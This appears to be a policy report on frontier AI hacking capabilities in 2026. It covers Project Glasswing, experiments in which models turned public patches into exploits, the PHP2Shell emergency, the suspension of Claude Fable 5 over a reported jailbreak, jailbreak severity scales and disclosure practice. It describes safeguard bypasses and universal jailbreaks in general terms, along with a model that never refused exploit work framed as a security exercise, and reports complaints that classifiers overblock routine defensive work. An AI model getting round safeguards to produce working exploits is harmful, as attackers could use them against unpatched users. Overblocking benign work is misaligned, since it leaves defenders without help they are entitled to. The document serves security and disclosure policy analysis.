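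This dispute affects how much governments could gain by acting against distillation. Suppose a follower is five months behind and distillation saves it three months. Stopping all distillation would lengthen the lag to eight months. If distillation saves only two weeks, stopping it would lengthen the lag to about five and a half months. In both cases, identity checks that make distillation harder also burden ordinary customers.

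### Unauthorised access and theft

In spring 2026, people without permission gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was meant only for selected partners. Such intruders lose access once the developer notices them and closes the account or connection they used.

Someone who steals a model's weights has no lag in capability, and may get the model before the public does. But the stolen copy won't improve unless they train it further or steal the next version.

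The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Even without theft, cheaper computing, published methods and distillation could explain the lags that AISI and Epoch AI have measured. But these measurements cover only models that researchers can test. A government could have stolen a leading model and kept it for its own hackers without changing the published lag of several months.

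## Giving defenders a head start, and the race from software fix to attack

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that build or protect widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. This is defender-first access, and Anthropic named its programme Project Glasswing.

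### Who got Mythos Preview

Earlier models could often find flaws but rarely turned them into attacks. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to build working attacks from known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, and the model succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the newer model succeeded 181 times.

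Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, points out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. He still thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had noticed the same change and had nothing to sell. They had recently gone from receiving worthless AI-written reports to many good ones, and curl's lead developer was spending hours a day on them.

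About 50 organisations joined Project Glasswing at first, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet its security requirements before getting access, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose the partners itself, which invites the objection that a private company shouldn't decide who gets access.

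Two hundred organisations is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the best tools. At the time, it lacked safeguards against misuse for hacking that were both strong and precise enough, so it didn't open access that widely until it released Fable 5 later in June.

Anthropic also forecast on June 2 that many other AI companies would have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached that level in August, and Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. One early model doesn't refute a forecast about many companies, but a defender who had planned on having six months would have been about three months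 late.

### OpenAI's narrower limits

OpenAI has mostly restricted hacking abilities rather than whole models. It limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 for security work. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would also hold back the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, organisations have to register to use the OpenAI and Anthropic models that are best at exploiting flaws. Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, gives defenders early access to the company's leading models.

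In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from everyone outside the programme, even people who wanted it for ordinary programming. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to stop people from using it for attacks. By May, some people were calling GPT-5.5 "Mythos-like hacking, open to all", according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026). This was an exaggeration, since GPT-5.5 had classifiers and was worse than Mythos Preview at building attacks. But AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking in six hours, whereas an outsider would have had to get into somebody's account to use Mythos Preview at all.

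Withholding a model gives stronger protection against jailbreaks, but it costs the developer sales and costs the public a useful product.

### What the head start produced

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has published the most detailed results. It began working with Anthropic before Mythos Preview was announced. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. According to Anthropic, that is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

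Mythos Preview found many more flaws. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 that the model had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some flaws had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, although researchers and automated tools had been searching the code all that time.

In 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month. The monthly total rose to 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April, about 17 times the usual number. Outsiders reported 41 of April's flaws. Mozilla found another 111 itself, partly with Mythos Preview and partly with other models and older methods.

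Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows how much of this depended on people. Mozilla had already built a system in which a model tests the possible bugs it finds and discards those it can't reproduce. It had practised with Opus 4.6, so its engineers only had to swap in Mythos Preview when it arrived. More than 100 people then contributed code to the fixes, and others checked reports, tested the repairs and managed the releases. An organisation that got the same model on the same day, without that system or those people, would have used much of its head start getting organised.

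The figures for Glasswing as a whole are much less informative. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but when Anthropic announced the expansion, it didn't say how many they had fixed. In late September, Fasano and colleagues were still citing the 10,000 discoveries. Spread evenly over 50 partners, that would be about 200 flaws each, fewer than Mozilla fixed in one month. A project with two volunteers probably couldn't fix that many, though a company with Mozilla's staff could. Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and said it would shift its support towards those tasks.

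Other organisations were also publishing more flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Not all of these came from Glasswing, since many researchers were using other models by then.

Any of these counts is hard to convert into a number of attacks prevented. Attackers might never have found some of the flaws, and Mozilla usually doesn't check whether a flaw is exploitable because it would rather spend the time fixing more of them. Mozilla also says that a single serious flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to break through several layers of protection. But an attacker who needs three flaws in a row is stuck if Mozilla fixes any one of them and no substitute exists, so even modest fixes can be valuable.

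### How a fix reaches users

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix, and in between the work passes through several hands.

Somebody has to check each security report. PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, has a security team of volunteers and paid developers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone on the team gives a verdict. With AI, writing a report takes much less work than checking one, so a small team can fall behind even if every report is correct.

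Next, the maintainers write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. The flaw should still be secret at this point. Projects often agree on an embargo, which means the people who know about a flaw keep quiet until everyone can get the fix.

The patch gap begins when the fix becomes visible. Attackers can then compare the old version of the program with the new one to work out roughly where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't updated is still exposed to it.

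When the gap begins depends on how a project releases its fixes. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before there is a release to install. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 19 days for the 18 Firefox patches it studied, during which even careful users had no update to install. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows private and releases most fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so attackers and users get them at the same time. But installing them takes longer. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled computers, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

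These are the fast cases, and some devices never get an update. The delays were tolerable when turning a fix into an attack was slow, specialised work. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. Xiao and colleagues also mention WannaCry, a weaker example because the exploit it used, EternalBlue, existed before Microsoft's fix.

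### Turning fixes into attacks

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of this specialised work a model can do. They gave several Claude models the 18 Firefox patches with some basic information about each, but not the private reports. The models had no internet access, and the researchers switched off their safeguards.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built working attacks for 8. The first attack took just under an hour, and all 8 took about 12 hours, counting the fastest of three attempts at each. Opus 4.8, then the best publicly available Claude model, triggered 11 flaws but built only 2 attacks. Mozilla had published the fix for the flaw used in the first attack 18 days before users could install it.

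The second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had to work from compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws and produced eight full attack chains, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. The chains cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced a full chain, though Opus 4.8 came close.

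Microsoft had rated 14 of these 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a full attack from one rated "unlikely". Administrators often use such ratings to decide which updates can wait. The ratings reflect what human experts find worth the effort, so they may be a poor guide once attackers can use a model to do the tedious work.

At that point only Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview. By October, Epoch AI's researchers could run a similar test with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model built attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using information public at the time of each release. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files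 on their computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. Spread across six versions, that is about $17,000 per version. The lower figure is more relevant to a criminal group that already has a working set-up and wants to attack each new release. The higher one is closer to what a beginner might face, though a beginner could also learn from other people's work.

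The published fixes weren't enough by themselves. All the attacks on the most recent versions also used a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so future attacks of this kind should be harder, at least until someone finds another such flaw. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, even after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and Moonshot released a stronger one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a few days later.

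GLM-5.3 and the companies hosting it never refused the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

### What faster releases can achieve

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. To see how much this helps, suppose a project publishes fixes on random days and then ships them to users at fixed intervals. The exposure in this table is the average time during which attackers have a working attack but users can't yet install the fix.

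| Time between releases | Time attackers need | Average exposure before release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 14 days | 3.5 days |
| 4 weeks | 1 day | 13 days |
| 1 week | 1 day | 2.6 days |

In this example, faster attacks nearly quadruple the exposure, and weekly releases then bring it below its original level. The example leaves out the time users take to install an update, which weekly releases don't shorten. It also assumes that attackers need a day for the whole job, but someone who prepares in advance could be faster. All six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 attacked came out after Mozilla had sped up its releases.

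Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release sooner, and publishing them separately when an attacker could combine the flaws. Private fixes are awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally work in public. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting important code in programming languages that rule out common mistakes. A redesign of this kind worked for Mozilla, which had earlier changed part of Firefox to block a whole class of attacks. Mozilla's records show that Mythos Preview tried that route many times and failed.

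### What the experiments leave out

Besides having an attack that works in a laboratory, real attackers have to choose targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, without the full browser's protective layers. Their Windows attacks started from an account on the computer, so a real attacker would first have needed a way in. Epoch AI's test was more complete, but it took place offline, with nobody watching for intruders.

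The experiments also don't show how many criminals want to do this. Many can already make money from stolen passwords or from flaws that companies left unpatched years ago, and may see little reason to pay for something new. Spy agencies have different aims but may already employ people who can build such attacks. The change is probably largest for groups in between, which have money and a motive but no experts.

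Nobody sees every real attack. A victim may not know how an intruder got in, and attackers with a working method will try to keep it secret. A low number of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that few people are using AI this way.

### The PHP emergency

On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

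The PHP project had known about one of the flaws since 2024, when it came up around the time of an outside security audit, but the security team couldn't agree on a fix. Some options would have broken existing programs, and others might have made servers easier to overload. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, recounts that work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

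In 2026, several organisations used AI to audit PHP. On August 11 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws and showed how serious they were. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws. The audits helped mainly by showing that a problem the team had put aside was an emergency. Because several organisations found the same flaws, the audits also suggest that attackers with similar tools could have found them.

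After August 11, the fix became the top priority for the PHP Foundation's security staff, but it still took ten weeks. The flaws were in code that nearly every request to a PHP website passes through, so a mistake in the fix could have broken a large part of the web.

The vulnerabilities stayed secret for most of that time. On October 19, rumours began to spread on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) dates the leak to one day before the planned disclosure.

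On October 20 the project also warned its users to prepare for a release at 14:00 UTC the next day. It did not describe the flaws, and it reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked, according to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. Such a warning helps administrators get staff ready, but it also lets attackers know there is something worth looking for. A month earlier, Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted an open-source developer whose AI agents could find a flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. If that is generally true, even a vague warning gives attackers a head start.

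Early on October 21, before the official release, the company Chainguard published software packages containing the fix. It had received the fix in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, examined the reports and found them unconvincing. Amazon recorded one attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), but that doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Publishing early gave Chainguard's customers protection a few hours sooner but put everyone else who ran PHP at some risk.

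Even after the release, administrators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed. Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Taking a site offline was disruptive, but it protected the site immediately, even if the owner hadn't found the fix.

The fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later, because the project no longer updates older versions. Greig reports a survey that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of these were running a version the project no longer updated, and only 85,000 had been running the newest versions available before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

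### How many attacks followed

By October 26, five days after the release, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most were probes, but 171 of the addresses had sent attack code. The busiest hour so far was that morning. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that he had set up to be easy to attack.

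But there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. Trail of Bits had a private attack that its chief executive described as reliable on ordinary servers, so a dependable attack seems to have been possible. Either criminals hadn't built one in those five days or they were using it quietly.

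In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known attacks doesn't settle this, because the reaction may have helped keep it low. Administrators patched in a hurry, and many of the easiest targets were offline on the first day. The flaws may also have been harder to exploit than people feared, and a calmer response may have worked as well. Testing these explanations would require comparing similar servers that were patched at different speeds, and the abandoned versions of PHP could eventually make that possible.

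A hurried fix can also be incomplete. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that on November 19 the project fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because October's repair hadn't fully worked. Everyone who had updated in October had to update again.

### Who gained

Firefox's users are almost certainly safer because Mozilla got Mythos Preview early. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in April, four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and Firefox installs updates automatically. Mozilla also argues that defenders can win in the long term, because a program has a finite number of flaws and Mythos Preview can find every kind that a human expert can. Garfinkel and Dafoe made a similar prediction, that better search would eventually favour defenders of software.

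Firefox hasn't reached that point yet. Mozilla said in the spring that it hadn't found all the hidden flaws, and in October Epoch AI's attacks used one that remained. Mozilla adds the condition that programmers must still be able to understand the code. If AI writes ever more complicated software, new flaws could appear as fast as models find the old ones.

People who update slowly may be worse off when defenders get better models, because defenders then publish many more fixes. Each fix that Mozilla or Microsoft publishes protects those who install it, but it also gives attackers a hint about how to attack those who haven't. Suppose a factory installs updates three months late. If its suppliers publish 25 fixes a month, its software has about 75 known flaws at any time. At 100 fixes a month, it has about 300. Those flaws existed before, but few attackers knew about them or could have used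 them. Now a model can turn some of them into attacks for a few thousand dollars or less.

This isn't a good reason to stop fixing flaws, since attackers with GLM-5.3 can also search for them without hints. But it does mean Glasswing's count of discoveries measures the easier part of the work. The software developer jyn argued in September that finding and fixing flaws across the industry had become feasible, and that the hard part left was getting the fixes installed. A better model can only partly help with that. It can write a patch for an old hospital scanner, but somebody still has to certify the patch, schedule the downtime and visit the machine.

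## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the handling of reported bypasses

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards against hacking, and the US government responded with export controls. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used such controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

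The controls also covered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use.

### Three days in June

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic when Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

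Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the first days after release and told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

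At about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. An official told Axios that the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including the American users the order didn't mention. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this was the goal, according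 to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress hadn't designed these powers for a public service whose users send questions to a model but never receive it. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, as in Daniel Bernstein's 1990s encryption case.

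### Getting the models back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA disagreed, so Anthropic made further fixes.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

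The model with fewer safeguards came back first. The government could check a list of partners, whereas releasing Fable 5 to the public meant relying on the disputed safeguards. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners and some of its American ones. Fable 5 went back online the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

### How serious the bypass was

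According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this would have helped an attacker.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the withdrawal, called the flaws minor and previously known. It said the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

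Officials described a much more serious problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

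Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company first responded that the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, and another told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call. The two sides also disagree about the original release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, while an administration official said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

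A slow response wouldn't make the flaws Amazon reported any more dangerous, but officials could still reasonably worry about it, because they would depend on the company to act quickly if somebody found a worse jailbreak.

Many outside experts thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to SC Media. They argued that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

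This goes further than Anthropic's own defence. At least for exploiting flaws, it is hard to reconcile with the Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 without safeguards built a full working attack about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's narrower argument, that Amazon's researchers hadn't reached those abilities, is stronger.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models show that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique got past only an outer layer of precautions, which blocks requests that are probably harmless. Trying the technique on more dangerous tasks would be the obvious way to check this. The government ran its own tests, according to a US official, but hasn't published them.

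Amazon's report is also unpublished. A reporter interviewed by PBS in June said little was known about what had alarmed the researchers. It isn't clear whether the other five companies had found the same bypass or different ones, or were only passing on concerns. Anthropic understood that the government had received just one potential jailbreak. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method. No evidence for this has appeared, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with it.

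On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations, legal authority and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The bypass looks minor from the public evidence, but this judgement relies heavily on Anthropic's own tests and on experts who read a report that nobody else can check.

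### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups, which it described after Fable 5's return:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include building exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Security professionals do this work too, but Fable 5 can't tell whether a user has permission.
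- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and, by mistake, some benign ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Because of it, a jailbreak can get past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous, and Anthropic says Amazon's result was of this kind.

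Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed. At a 99% blocking rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once, compared with about 10% at 99.9%.

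Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. It says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is some independent support, though the account of it comes from Anthropic.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, it was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Anthropic had said that public models could find the flaws without any bypass. The fix may therefore have changed which model answers these requests more than what a user can learn.

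The new classifier also wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more. CyberScoop reported that security professionals had already complained about Fable 5 blocking routine defensive work. In July Moussouris argued that such safeguards leave software flaws in place by making them harder for defenders to find. For example, a hospital programmer who can't get help with suspicious code may leave it as it is.

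The 99% figure also does not apply to any other bypass. An attacker who knows ten bypasses can still try the other nine. Retraining might have weakened some of those too, but the developer would have to test them to find out.

Separate tests give better evidence of how strong Fable 5's safeguards are overall. In July, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Attackers with more money or time might still break Fable 5's safeguards.

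### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, which contributed to the trouble in June. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

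A grader scores the jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or which greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that finds only one particular flaw scores 0.
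- Ease of weaponization is how little work a person needs to turn the technique into an attack once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

The grader adds the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

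If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops there and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw found in widely used software and made public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

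Under this rule, the dispute over Amazon's report is about capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the gain is zero and so is the severity. If officials are right that the bypass opened the model's full hacking abilities, the gain is high. The other measures could change the severity only if officials are right. Even with a perfect scale, settling the dispute would have required a test of the technique by someone both sides trusted.

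Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much danger it adds. But it also means that a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that was serious in June might get a much lower score now that people can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. If every developer used this reasoning to excuse its own weak spots, all of them could leave the same ability exposed. Shevlane and Dafoe raised a similar objection to scientists who defend publishing their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway.

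CNAS had proposed its own four measures on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but aren't identical:

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it produces? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one subject or across several |
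| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate measure | Depth |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate measure |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because it would directly record whether a jailbreak works only for single questions or also for longer, multi-step tasks. CNAS notes that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and extended the method to such tasks within days. Under Anthropic's draft, a grader would have to account for this difference under another measure, such as capability gain.

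CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA, rather than the developer, to assess reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a response in proportion to the risk, such as asking for a patch, limiting the model to verified users or cutting off public access. Neither proposal sets the level of severity that would justify withdrawing a model, which officials had to judge on June 12.

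### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

Amazon's chief executive could reach the treasury secretary in a day. Most people who find a jailbreak have a much harder time getting anyone to act on it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Both look for jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better treatment of researchers, but they also have direct experience of the problem.

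In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no programme for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google users could give a bad answer a thumbs-down but could not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI offered an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

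OpenAI and Anthropic ran bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from revealing any jailbreak without permission, even after the company had fixed it. The agreements also didn't clearly allow researchers to warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

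The companies then graded the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers couldn't see. A developer that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to give a successful attack a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from responding, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

Anthropic's treatment of hacking became much more open after the suspension. It launched a programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone could join without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants could publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and could tell other affected companies. But Anthropic didn't pay them, and the programme didn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, which seems likely because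 Anthropic announced the programme on the day the export controls ended.

### Secrecy until there is a fix

There is a good case for keeping a serious jailbreak secret at first. Publishing it immediately would let anyone use it, including people who could never have found it themselves. The developer of a hosted model can block the technique for every user at once, so a short delay can prevent a lot of misuse. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows this reasoning. The independent AI evaluator warns developers before publishing universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses that they could feasibly fix.

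This argument is weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. Users of a hosted model don't have to install the fix, so publishing a jailbreak after an effective fix should be less risky than publishing a software flaw. Publication also lets other researchers check the fix and lets the public see how long it took.

The risk remains if the jailbreak also works on other companies' models. Those companies need time to fix their models too, which is a reason to tell all of them during the secret period. Waiting until every copy of an open-weight model is safe would mean waiting forever, so somebody would have to weigh the benefit of publishing the technique against the harm it could still do.

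Barton-Cooper and Gleave want secrecy to have a time limit and researchers to be free to tell governments. They propose an independent clearing house to manage this. It would accept reports all year, grade them against a public standard, and warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After developers had a reasonable time to make repairs, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from money contributed by developers, and release statistics on how long fixes took.

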